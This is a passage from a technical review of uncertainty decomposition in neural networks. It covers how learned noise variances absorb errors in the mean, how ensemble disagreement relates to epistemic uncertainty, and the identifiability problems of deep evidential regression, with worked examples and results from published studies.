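Hold the predicted mean μ̂ fixed at an input x and look for the variance v with the lowest expected loss. Without its constant term, the expected Gaussian loss is

$$\tfrac12\left[\log v + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat\mu)^2\big]}{v}\right]$$

Its derivative with respect to v is zero when v equals the expected squared distance between y and μ̂. Since y = f(x) + ε, that distance is the noise ε plus the fixed gap f(x) − μ̂(x). The noise averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes when we square and average:

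$$v^*(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat\mu(x)\big)^2$$

If the noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2, the network learns a variance of 5.

This result is compatible with the Gaussian loss being a proper scoring rule. The loss is lowest overall when the mean is right, and the second term is then zero. But if scarce data, regularisation or early stopping keeps the mean from being right, the variance output includes the resulting error. This is how the aleatoric estimates in Jiménez and colleagues' simulation became so inflated.

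A variance of 5 is correct for a prediction interval. If the errors in the mean at similar inputs are Gaussian with a variance of 4, a 95% interval based on a variance of 5 contains 95% of the outcomes, so checking the interval on held-out data won't reveal that four fifths of the "noise" is error in the mean. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the interval, but it does matter to someone deciding whether to buy a better sensor, because a perfect sensor would remove at most 1 of the 5.

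An ensemble's total variance includes part of this error twice. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati, 2026), a study of networks that predict molecular energies, derives the size of the overlap. Suppose the true mean is 0, the noise variance is 1, and two networks predict means of 1 and 3. Their learned variances are the noise plus their squared errors, 2 and 10, which average to an aleatoric term of 6. The epistemic term, the variance of the two means, is 1, so the total is 7. But the averaged prediction is 2, and its expected squared error is only 1 + 4 = 5.

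If each network's variance output matches its own squared error, the total variance always exceeds the squared error of the averaged prediction by twice the epistemic variance. Averaging the predictions lowers the squared error by exactly the epistemic variance, but the decomposition adds that variance to the total instead of subtracting it.

### When the network memorises its training points

The derivation assumed that the predicted mean is independent of the noise in the outcomes. That is true of new outcomes but not of the training data, because the network has adjusted its mean to fit them. On a training point, the cross term survives:

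$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat\mu)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\mu-f)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(\hat\mu-f)\big]$$

A network that memorises its training points predicts μ̂ = y, so its error μ̂ − f equals the noise. The right-hand side becomes σ² + σ² − 2σ² = 0, and the learned variance approaches zero however noisy the data are.

Milder overfitting still shrinks the residuals, but by less. In a linear regression with p coefficients, fitted by least squares to n points with constant noise variance σ², the expected average squared residual is σ²(1 − p/n). With 50 coefficients and 100 points, this average is expected to be half the noise variance.

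Once the residual at a point is zero, nothing in the loss stops the variance from shrinking. The remaining term, ½ log v, falls from −2.3 at a variance of 0.01 to −6.9 at one millionth, and it has no lower limit. Implementations such as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' therefore set a minimum variance. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yi and Bessa, 2026) also describes a failure that occurs when the variance becomes very large. Its gradient then almost vanishes, so training corrects it very slowly.

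The learned variance can therefore overestimate the noise where the curve is hard to fit and underestimate it where the network has memorised a few points.

### Why badly fitted regions stay badly fitted

Errors in the mean would matter less if training steadily removed them, but the Gaussian loss can slow this down. Its gradient with respect to the predicted mean is

$$\frac{\hat\mu(x)-y}{\hat\sigma^2(x)}$$

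whereas squared error has no divisor. Suppose a network misses by 0.1 in one region, where it predicts a variance of 0.01, and by 1 in another, where it predicts a variance of 1. Under squared error, the pull on the mean is ten times stronger in the second region. Under the Gaussian loss the pulls are 10 and 1, so training concentrates on the region that already fits well. Seitzer and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" effect.

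They demonstrated it on an easy problem, the curve y = 0.4 sin(2πx) with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. A network trained with the Gaussian loss still fitted part of the curve badly after ten million updates.

The network first learned roughly the best straight line, and its predicted variance grew to match its errors. It then began to fit the curve from the left, where the variance shrank and the gradients grew. Dividing by the variance affects the mean in the same way as sampling the training points unevenly. The equivalent chance of drawing a given point from the neglected region fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

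The noise estimate can be far too large. If the predicted mean stays flat across a full cycle of this curve, the average squared error is about 0.08, 800 times the true noise variance of 0.0001.

Kendall and Gal saw the weighting as an advantage because it lets a network discount outliers. Seitzer and colleagues agree that this is desirable if the predicted variance reflects noise. In one of their datasets, where the task is to predict how an object will move when an agent acts on it, the predicted variance did not reflect noise. The network gave high variance, and therefore little weight, to the points with non-trivial physical interactions, which were the most important to predict correctly.

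### Reweighting the loss

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, published in 2022, multiplies each point's loss by σ̂^{2β}, with β between 0 and 1. The training code treats this multiplier as a constant when it computes gradients, so the gradient for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\hat\mu(x)-y}{\hat\sigma^{2-2\beta}(x)}$$

Setting β = 0 gives the original loss, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5, which divides the error in the mean's gradient by the predicted standard deviation. With this setting, both pulls in the two-region example equal 1.

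With β = 0.5, the root mean squared error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on the moving-object task and from 2.25 to 1.12 on a standard dataset about the energy use of buildings, though training with plain squared error reached 0.92 on the latter. For predicting depth from photographs, the error fell slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood worsened from −4.52 to −7.50.

The reweighted loss changes how quickly the network fits each region but not where the minimum lies. For a fixed mean, the best variance is still the noise variance plus the squared error of that mean. The method can therefore improve the noise estimate only by improving the mean, and if the network is too small to fit the curve, the noise estimate will still include the network's error.

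### Removing the noise from the labels

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *One Step Closer to Unbiased Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that papers on separating the two kinds of uncertainty usually report prediction error and never compare the estimated noise with the true noise. They made that comparison and proposed a method that tries to estimate the noise in each training label.

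Their method starts from a trained mean network. It gives every training point an adjustable noise value and uses a variance function to scale these values at each input. Training subtracts the scaled noise from the labels and adjusts the noise values and the variance function so that the cleaned labels match the predicted means. After each update, the method rescales the noise values to mean 0 and variance 1, either over the whole dataset or, if the noise varies with the input, within segments of it.

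To test the method, Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 points from the curve x(1 + sin x) with known noise. They also added known noise to the depth labels of NYUv2 and used an existing depth network as the mean.

| Problem | True noise variance | Standard estimate | Denoising estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, Bayesian network | 0.5 | 2.41 | 1.12 |
| Curve, Bayesian network | 1 | 3.20 | 1.87 |
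| Curve, Bayesian network | 8 | 10.35 | 9.03 |
| Depth | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Depth | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Depth | 1 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

The standard estimates confirm the identity. On the depth task, the estimate exceeds the added noise by 0.09 or 0.10 at every noise level, as expected if the excess is the fixed network's squared error plus any noise already in the labels. On the curve, the excess is always around 2. This is a modest error when the noise variance is 8, but when it is 0.5 the estimate is almost five times the true value.

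The denoising estimates are closer to the truth in every row. A five-network ensemble on the curve showed the same pattern with smaller gains. When the noise varied with the input, the method was usually better.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than one would expect from the table. Zhang and colleagues show that, for constant noise and a large dataset, their estimate approaches the noise variance plus the variance of the errors in the predicted mean, whereas the standard estimate adds the mean square of those errors. Their method therefore removes only the effect of the average error. Suppose the noise variance is 1. If the predicted mean is 2 too high everywhere, the standard estimate is 5 and the denoising estimate is 1, which is correct. If the predicted mean is 2 too high at half the inputs and 2 too low at the other half, both estimates are 5.

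A network trained to convergence on squared error should have almost no average offset on its training data, because adjusting the constant in its output layer would remove any offset. The gains on the curve therefore suggest that the mean networks had not fully converged, or that the denoising did not reach its theoretical optimum. With constant noise, a user could get the same theoretical benefit by subtracting the average residual before computing the variance.

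### Training the mean and the variance in turn

Yi and Bessa's method, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids learning the mean and the variance at the same time. It has three steps:

1. Train a mean network with a constant noise variance, which amounts to ordinary squared-error training.
2. Hold the mean fixed and train a separate variance network on the squared residuals.
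3. Hold the variance fixed and train a Bayesian neural network, which supplies a new mean and the epistemic variance.

A user can then repeat the second and third steps with the new mean. In Yi and Bessa's experiments, one repetition was enough.

The second step uses a different loss. If the outcomes are Gaussian and the mean is right, the squared residuals follow a Gamma distribution whose mean is the noise variance. The variance network outputs the shape α and rate λ of this distribution, and the estimated noise variance is α/λ. With the shape fixed at one half, this loss equals the Gaussian loss, apart from terms that don't depend on the network. Any advantage must come from the adjustable shape and from gradients that stay manageable when the variance is very large or very small.

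Yi and Bessa tested the method on data from computer simulations of materials deforming under load, where they knew the true aleatoric uncertainty. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true noise distributions, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.0210 with 50 training sequences and 0.0067 with 1,000. The distances were larger, at 0.0426 and 0.0104, when they instead used Seitzer and colleagues' loss in the second step.

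As the training set grew, the root mean squared error of the predicted mean fell from 15.05 to 4.82, a factor of about 3.1. The noise estimate's distance from the true noise fell by about the same factor. More data would improve both anyway, but we would expect similar declines if much of the remaining error in the noise estimate comes from error in the mean.

Bayesian networks and ensembles that learned the mean and variance jointly overestimated the noise, but a single network trained jointly with the β = 0.5 loss estimated it about as well as the full three-step method. The advantage of the three-step method is that it gives a good mean, a good noise estimate and an epistemic variance together.

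Their second dataset with known noise contains photographs of faces, each with age guesses from many people. The three-step method came closest to the true noise, with a distance of 13.50, compared with 18.56 for the single network and 20.39 for a jointly trained Bayesian network. But its root mean squared error was 17.72, presumably in years. Zhang and colleagues show two photographs from the same dataset whose age guesses have standard deviations of only 1.1 and 5.9 years. With errors that large in the mean, any variance network would be unlikely to recover the noise.

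Separate training does not change the identity, because for a fixed mean the Gamma loss also has its minimum where α/λ equals the average squared residual. Yi and Bessa explicitly assume that the error in the mean vanishes as the amount of data grows. Their aleatoric estimate rose along with the epistemic one on image datasets where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, and they attribute part of the increase to unwanted inflation of the noise estimate.

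### Labels with no noise at all

Tolloso and colleagues provide the clearest test, because their labels contain no observation noise. Their networks predict the energy of a molecule from the types and positions of its atoms. The training energies come from deterministic quantum-chemical calculations, so a given method always assigns the same energy to the same arrangement of atoms. An aleatoric term that recovered the noise variance would therefore be zero.

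The aleatoric term was usually larger than the epistemic term. For a typical test arrangement in the energy range of the training data, it made up 72% of the predictive variance in ensembles trained only on the accurate energies.

Those ensembles learned from 5,000 energies calculated with an accurate but computationally demanding method. Tolloso and colleagues compared them with multi-fidelity ensembles, which were first trained on 50,000 energies from a less demanding approximation and then fine-tuned on the same 5,000. Each ensemble had ten networks, and the experiment ran on five different splits of the data.

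Multi-fidelity training reduced the prediction error and lowered the aleatoric share from 72% to 63%. It also made the aleatoric term better at ranking predictions by their error. For new arrangements of familiar molecules, the term's rank correlation with squared error rose from 0.37 to 0.46. This correlation can only reflect how hard each molecule is to predict, although real observation noise could also correlate with squared error in other data.

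However, the size of the aleatoric term became less reliable. During fine-tuning, the error on the training molecules kept falling while the error on new ones barely changed. The predicted variance fell with the training error, and on new molecules it ended up 10 to 100 times smaller than the squared error. Tolloso and colleagues suggest that the variance output had fitted the small residuals of the training set and predicted similarly small errors for new molecules, which is the memorisation failure described above.

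They measured the mismatch by sorting predictions into groups and dividing the gap between squared error and predicted variance by the predicted variance. For unfamiliar molecules, this relative gap reached about 80 after 100 rounds of fine-tuning, compared with about 14 after 300 rounds of training on the accurate energies alone. For arrangements with higher energies than any in training, the values were about 200 and 70. Stopping fine-tuning early avoided most of this increase. The networks that performed best on validation data had gone through only one to three rounds, although even these understated the high-energy errors.

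The aleatoric term was also useful for selecting new training data. Tolloso and colleagues used each ensemble to select 500 of 2,500 high-energy arrangements to add to its training set. For the multi-fidelity ensembles, selecting the arrangements with the highest aleatoric term gave an error over 0.002 electronvolts per atom lower than selecting at random, and selecting by epistemic variance did no better. If the term had measured irreducible noise, selecting by it would have added the arrangements from which there was least to learn.

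### Measuring the same input twice

All these methods use one outcome per input, and such data alone cannot distinguish a smooth curve plus noise from a jagged curve that passes through every point without noise. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how smooth the true relation is, whether the modeller states it or builds it into the network.

A second outcome at the same input removes the need for that assumption. Write the two outcomes as y₁ = f(x) + ε₁ and y₂ = f(x) + ε₂, with independent noise. The true mean cancels in the difference, so

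$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-y_2)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)^2\big] = \sigma^2(x)$$

This formula doesn't use the network's predictions, so its result doesn't depend on how accurate they are. In the example with a noise variance of 1 and a mean that is off by 2, half the squared difference averages 1, while the squared residual averages 5.

The pair can also be used to estimate the squared error in the mean. The product of the two residuals, (y₁ − μ̂)(y₂ − μ̂), averages (f − μ̂)² because the independent noise terms average out. If the network predicts 10 and the outcomes are 13 and 11, the squared residuals average 5, the product of the residuals is 3 and half the squared difference between the outcomes is 2. The last two always add up to the first, so the average squared error of each pair is the sum of an estimate of excess risk (the product) and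 an estimate of noise (half the squared difference).

A single pair gives a very rough estimate of the noise variance. With Gaussian noise, half the squared difference has a standard deviation of √2 times that variance, so getting within about 10% takes 200 pairs at similar inputs. If the noise varies with the input, a second network can learn its variance. According to *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), Lahlou and colleagues do this for regression by training a network to predict the squared difference.

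When two inputs are close but not identical, half the squared difference between their targets also includes half the squared change in the true mean, which can noticeably inflate the noise estimate. On the steepest part of Seitzer and colleagues' sine curve, inputs 0.001 apart would overstate the noise variance by only 3%, but inputs 0.01 apart would give about four times the true value.

The repeats must also vary in everything that the model treats as noise. Repeated readings from one bearing differ only by sensor error, so they miss the unrecorded differences between bearings with the same recorded inputs. The spread of the repeats also differs from the noise when the model predicts their average. In the dataset of faces, Zhang and colleagues predict the average of about 38 guesses per photograph. If the guesses are independent with a standard deviation of 5.9 years, the noise in that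 average has a standard deviation of only about 1 year.

### Predicting pairs of outcomes

Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict both outcomes jointly and take the covariance it predicts between them as its epistemic uncertainty. They developed the method for discrete outcomes, but the identity behind it is easiest to see in regression.

Suppose a network can't distinguish two equally common types of bearing. One type lasts 110 weeks on average and the other 130, both with a noise variance of 58. The network predicts 120 weeks for every bearing, and single lifetimes have a variance of 158 around that prediction. Now take pairs of bearings of the same type. Within a type their lifetimes are independent, but across the whole group they are correlated, because a long-lived first bearing suggests that the second is also of the better type. Write g for the group of inputs that the network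 treats alike. By the law of total covariance,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_1,y_2\mid g) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(y_1,y_2\mid x)\mid g\big]}_{0} + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid g\big)$$

The covariance is therefore the variance of the true mean within the group, which is 100 here. The other 58 is noise.

The title of the paper comes from the same idea. A model cheats if it sees the first answer before predicting the second, and cheating improves the prediction only if the model was missing information. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and the model can't distinguish them, so it predicts heads with a probability of 50%. After one head, the probability of a second head from the same coin is 82%. The epistemic variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the squared distance from 50% to either true probability. If every coin were fair, the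 first toss would not change the prediction and the epistemic variance would be zero.

Johnson and colleagues prove that this works whenever the model's probabilities for pairs are calibrated, meaning they match the actual frequencies within each group. The model can be too crude to fit the data well, as long as its predicted correlations are right.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on an image classification task in which more than 50 people had labelled each picture, so the true label probabilities were approximately known. The networks trained on two randomly chosen labels per image. In a harder version, they made the labels more random and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares the predicted epistemic variance with the actual squared error of the predicted probabilities. SNGP is a type of network whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process.

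| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network with pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP with pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The SNGP rows are the most informative because they use the same type of network. Training on pairs left the actual error almost unchanged but raised the predicted error from a tenth of the actual error to within 4% of it. The ensemble's estimate was the same for both tasks, although its actual error nearly tripled.

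These results are for classification, and a regression model would need a joint distribution over two continuous outcomes, or at least a reliable estimate of their covariance. Calibration over pairs can also fail. On this small dataset, some models overfitted and produced negative variances, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty for negative values. Their guarantee averages over inputs from the distribution that supplied the pairs, so it doesn't extend to an untested bearing speed.

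## Does disagreement between networks measure what the model does not know?

Most datasets contain only one outcome per input, so people can't use pairs of outcomes for the same input to estimate the error in the predicted mean. Instead, they measure how much several networks disagree. They usually treat the networks as samples from a posterior over functions. If that is right, the variance of the networks' predicted means approximates the posterior variance. But it isn't obvious why networks trained from different random starts should vary in the way posterior samples would.

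Disagreement does not measure what the model does not know in the simple case of estimating an unknown mean. In the earlier example, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 4, so the posterior variance after four observations is 0.5. If we fit the mean five times by minimising squared error, each time from a different random start, all five runs end at the sample average, which is the only minimum of the loss. Their disagreement is zero, and it would also be zero after one observation.

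### When every network finds the same answer

Young proves a general version of this failure for models that learn from many simulated datasets how to predict from a new one. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best possible prediction, that this prediction is the only minimum of the expected loss, and that training approaches it from every random seed. Under these assumptions, any reasonable measure of disagreement falls to zero, while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change.

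Young tested this on the problem with a hidden bit J, in which the outcome at the untested input matches J 90% of the time. Nothing in the training data reveals J. In an ensemble that sampled the posterior, half the members would predict a probability of 10% and half 90%, and the mutual information would be the correct 0.368 nats. But a single network minimizes its expected log loss by predicting 50%. In ensembles of eight small networks, the measured mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The early value was closer to the truth only because the networks still differed from one another due to their random initializations.

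The outcomes there are yes or no, but the same thing happens in regression. The bearing in the earlier example lasts 100 weeks at high speed if the lubricant holds and 20 if it breaks down. Networks trained on many simulated machines, half of them with a lubricant that fails, would all predict a mean of 60 weeks and a noise variance of 1,600. The total variance is right, so the prediction interval is too, but the split puts all the variance in the aleatoric term when it belongs in the epistemic term. An engineer who trusted that split would see no reason to run the one test that could settle whether the lubricant holds.

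This theorem doesn't describe an ordinary deep ensemble. When the networks are trained on a single dataset with no outcomes at high speed, their predictions there don't affect the loss, so they can disagree.

### When many networks fit perfectly

Young's second theorem is closer to the ordinary case. It covers noiseless linear regression with more weights than training points, so many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly.

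Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training point has inputs (1, 0) and outcome 3. Gradient descent moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because the second input is zero and w₂ therefore doesn't affect the loss. The model then predicts 3 + 2w₂ at the query (1, 2). If the starting values have a standard deviation of α, the ensemble's variance at this query is 4α².

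In general, training changes the weights only along directions that the training inputs span. Write P_N x_* for the part of the query x_* that is perpendicular to all of them. The variance of the ensemble's predictions is then

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat\mu(x_*)\big) = \alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_* \rVert^2$$

If the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of τ, the Bayesian posterior variance is the same expression with τ² in place of α². The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct value. With a prior scale of τ = 1, the correct variance at the query above is 4, but the ensemble's variance is 16 with a starting scale of α = 2 and 1 with α = 0.5. Young confirmed the formula, with a median error of 1.9%, using ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training points. The ensemble matched the true posterior variance only where α equaled τ.

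Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty. That is right about the size of the estimate, but not about how it ranks inputs. Both formulas contain the squared length of P_N x_*, so in this model an ensemble ranks all inputs in the right order, whatever its starting scale. That order is enough to flag the least familiar inputs. It is no longer guaranteed to be right if some weights are likely to be much larger than others, because a common starting scale ignores the difference.

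### Ensembles that do sample the posterior

The mismatch has a known remedy, at least for linear models. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an ensemble samples the exact posterior if each member gets two extra sources of randomness. The noise must be Gaussian with a known variance σ², and the prior on each weight must be Gaussian with variance λ. Each member trains on its own copy of the targets, ỹᵢ, with fresh noise of variance σ² added. It also gets its own draw θ̃ from the prior, and a penalty pulls its weights toward that draw:

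$$\min_\theta \;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\tilde y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\lVert \theta - \tilde\theta \rVert^2$$

For the unknown mean with four observations, each member's loss is minimized at half the average of its noisy targets plus half its prior draw. The average of the added noise has a variance of 1, and so does the prior draw. The members' variance is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, which equals the posterior variance. Without either one of these sources of randomness, the variance drops to 0.25, and without both it drops to zero, as in the ordinary ensemble.

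For neural networks, Osband and colleagues recommend a variant with the same guarantee in the linear case. Each ensemble member is the sum of a trained network and a fixed network with random weights, called the random prior function. Training fits each sum to the data, so the members' predictions agree there. Far from the data, their predictions differ because their fixed networks differ.

The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear networks, so the case for random priors in deep learning is empirical. Osband and colleagues developed the method for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. If the agent has never received a reward, every member of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, which leaves no disagreement to guide exploration. Ensembles with random priors significantly outperformed those without them. This is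 good evidence that the extra disagreement is useful, but it does not show that the amount of disagreement is correct.

Young's theorem is consistent with this work. Young presents the inflation result as what remains of the same mechanism when the starting weights are not drawn from a prior. The modeller still has to choose the scale of random prior functions, and the epistemic estimate far from the data depends directly on that choice. The same is true of any Bayesian method. But the scale at least expresses an assumption about the function, whereas people usually choose starting weights to make training go smoothly.

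Osband and colleagues also show that duplicating every point in the training set doesn't change the distribution of dropout predictions, although more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. The distribution stays the same because the dropout rate doesn't depend on the amount of data. In the example of the unknown mean, four more observations with the same values as the first four would reduce the posterior variance from 0.5 to 0.33. Osband and colleagues concede that their lemma is somewhat contrived, and later methods tune the dropout rate to the data.

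### Training randomness and data variability

Deep ensembles work well in practice, which needs explaining if random seeds have so little to do with a posterior. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) offers an explanation based on the bootstrap, a statistical method that imitates new samples of data by reweighting the existing sample.

Their estimator retrains the model on many randomly reweighted versions of the training set and computes the mutual information across the retrained models. They prove that this estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows, provided that the model is correct and the data determine its parameters. They split the estimate into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to the random seeds. A deep ensemble trains on the full dataset without reweighting and estimates something very similar to the part due to seeds.

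Jain and Bates compared the parts on four classification tasks. For each task except ImageNet, they trained an ordinary ensemble of 25 networks and another ensemble of 25 on each of 25 reweighted datasets, 650 networks in total. For ImageNet, they used ten instead of 25. The table gives the slopes of lines fitted across the test points, so a slope of 0.11 means that the reweighting part was typically 11% of the seed part.

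| Task | Reweighting part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet (1.28 million photographs) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions (900 photographs) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| News topics (120,000 articles) | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Training randomness was the larger part in every case, and deep ensembles captured most of it. Judging by the slopes taken together, an ensemble recovers about 88% of the full bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 but only about half on the skin lesions, the smallest dataset. In regression, Jiménez and colleagues likewise found that about three quarters of the variance in their taxi experiment was procedural.

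Jain and Bates see these results as a theoretical justification for deep ensembles, since an ensemble captures most of an estimator that is correct for large datasets. This justification is weaker than it looks. If the data determined the parameters and training found the best ones, the random seed would make no difference, so the seed part would be zero, as it was for the unknown mean, and the proof would concern only the reweighting part. The finding that seeds dominate therefore suggests that these networks don't meet the proof's conditions, which Jain and Bates acknowledge may be unrealistic for deep networks.

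They also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. A larger ensemble does remove more of the procedural variance from the averaged prediction, but the reported epistemic value won't fall. That value measures the spread of the individual members, and adding members only makes the estimate of that spread more precise.

### One network with four outputs

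Deep evidential regression avoids ensembles altogether. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, train a single network to output a second-order distribution directly. For each input it has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution over the unknown mean and noise variance:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\gamma,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta)$$

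(The α here is unrelated to Young's starting scale.) The prediction is γ, and the two uncertainties follow from the standard variance decomposition:

$$\text{aleatoric} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric (noise) variance divided by ν, just as the variance of a sample average is the noise variance divided by the number of observations. We can therefore interpret ν as the number of imaginary observations behind the predicted mean. If α = 3, β = 16 and ν = 4, the aleatoric variance is 8 and the epistemic variance is 8/4 = 2.

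The training data contain neither means nor variances, so the loss scores the averaged prediction. Averaging the Gaussians over this second-order distribution gives a Student t distribution, which is similar to a Gaussian but has heavier tails. It has centre γ, squared width β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom. The loss for one data point is the negative log-likelihood of the outcome under this distribution plus a penalty:

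$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid \gamma,\nu,\alpha,\beta) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

The penalty reduces the imaginary evidence wherever the prediction is wrong. Amini and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimates are overconfident if its weight λ is zero and inflated if λ is too high.

The method did well in early tests. On a cubic curve with training inputs between −4 and 4, its epistemic uncertainty rose outside that range, as it should. On nine standard regression datasets, its log-likelihood was better than, or statistically tied with, the best result from dropout sampling and ensembles of five networks. It also needed only one pass, so it took about a quarter to a third as long as those methods.

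### Why the data do not fix the split

β and ν affect the likelihood only through the width of the Student t distribution, so any two settings with the same α and the same β(1 + ν)/ν fit every dataset equally well. The settings below all have α = 3 and give the same prediction for y.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
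| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The data can establish that the total is 10, but not how to divide it. The likelihood is the same in every row, so the good log-likelihoods on the nine datasets are not evidence for the split.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) points out this problem and shows that the penalty doesn't solve it. A lower ν always reduces the penalty, so the loss keeps falling as ν and β shrink together. In the limit, all the variance is epistemic, whatever the data.

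Training stops well before that limit, and the point where it stops explains why the method seems to work. Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment with 50 random seeds. The gradient that pushes ν down is proportional to the size of the current error, so ν falls fastest where the network is slow to fit the curve. Most of the drop happens in the first few rounds of training, when the errors are large. The epistemic output reflects how quickly the network converged at each input. Meinert and colleagues conclude that relative differences in this output may be informative but its numerical value is not.

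The aleatoric estimate was also wrong. It peaked at about 0.7, although the true noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the Student t distribution was close to 3, so the network had learned the noise, but the formulas assigned most of it to the epistemic term.

Meinert and colleagues propose using that width as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. They also change the penalty to divide each error by the predicted width, which stops noise alone from making a region look poorly understood. This worked better on a test with different noise levels on either side of a narrow peak. But on depth estimation, the new epistemic measure was less useful than the original, which was almost the same as the width. They say they can't fix the underlying problem and recommend the method only as a heuristic, for instance to decide when a person should take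 over.

### Whether another loss could do better

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* divides alternative losses into two groups, and a small example shows a problem with each. Suppose a network outputs a noise variance s and a distribution over predicted means with average m and variance V.

A loss in the first group, which includes deep evidential regression, averages the candidates and then scores the result. If both distributions are Gaussian, the averaged prediction has mean m and variance s + V. The loss depends on s and V only through their sum, so minimizing it does not determine how much of the variance belongs to each.

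A loss in the second group scores each candidate separately and then averages the scores. For squared error this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(y-\mu)^2\big] = (y-m)^2 + V$$

Any spread in the predicted means increases the loss, so the best V is zero however much data there is. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* proves the corresponding result for classification. For example, when a model learns a coin's bias this way, its loss is lowest if it assigns no uncertainty to its estimate of the bias, after any number of tosses.

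The same paper traces the difficulty to the data. Learning a distribution from examples requires samples from it. Outcomes are samples from the distribution of y, but each input has only one true distribution of y, so a sample of such distributions can't exist. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) generalises the argument and concludes that no loss seems to reward honest epistemic uncertainty the way proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts.

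Both groups therefore depend on an added penalty to produce a sensible epistemic value, which is not necessarily a flaw. If the loss is the log loss averaged over the candidates and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a prior, the minimum is the Bayesian posterior. But then the prior keeps the second-order distribution from collapsing, and a penalty chosen because it trains well does not have this Bayesian interpretation.

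Later work has not removed the problem. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) keeps Amini and colleagues' formulas and adds a regulariser because the training gradients vanish where uncertainty is high. The regulariser may help training, but the likelihood still doesn't determine the split. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) extends a related criticism to two other regression methods, including the one by Malinin and colleagues.

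Malinin and colleagues' network can be trained in two ways. The first avoids the shortage of samples by using the means and variances that an existing ensemble predicts for each input. Each mean and variance pair describes a whole distribution, so ordinary maximum likelihood can fit a second-order distribution to the pairs. The trained network runs faster than the ensemble but reproduces any flaws in the ensemble's disagreement. The second way trains on outcomes together with a set of unfamiliar inputs, on which the loss pulls the network toward a vague prior. A setting controls how much evidence the network assigns to familiar inputs by counting each ordinary training point many times.

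### Disagreement in larger networks

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that larger networks disagreed less in image classification, even though larger networks can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, as well as dropout networks, and varied the number of hidden units and the size of the training set.

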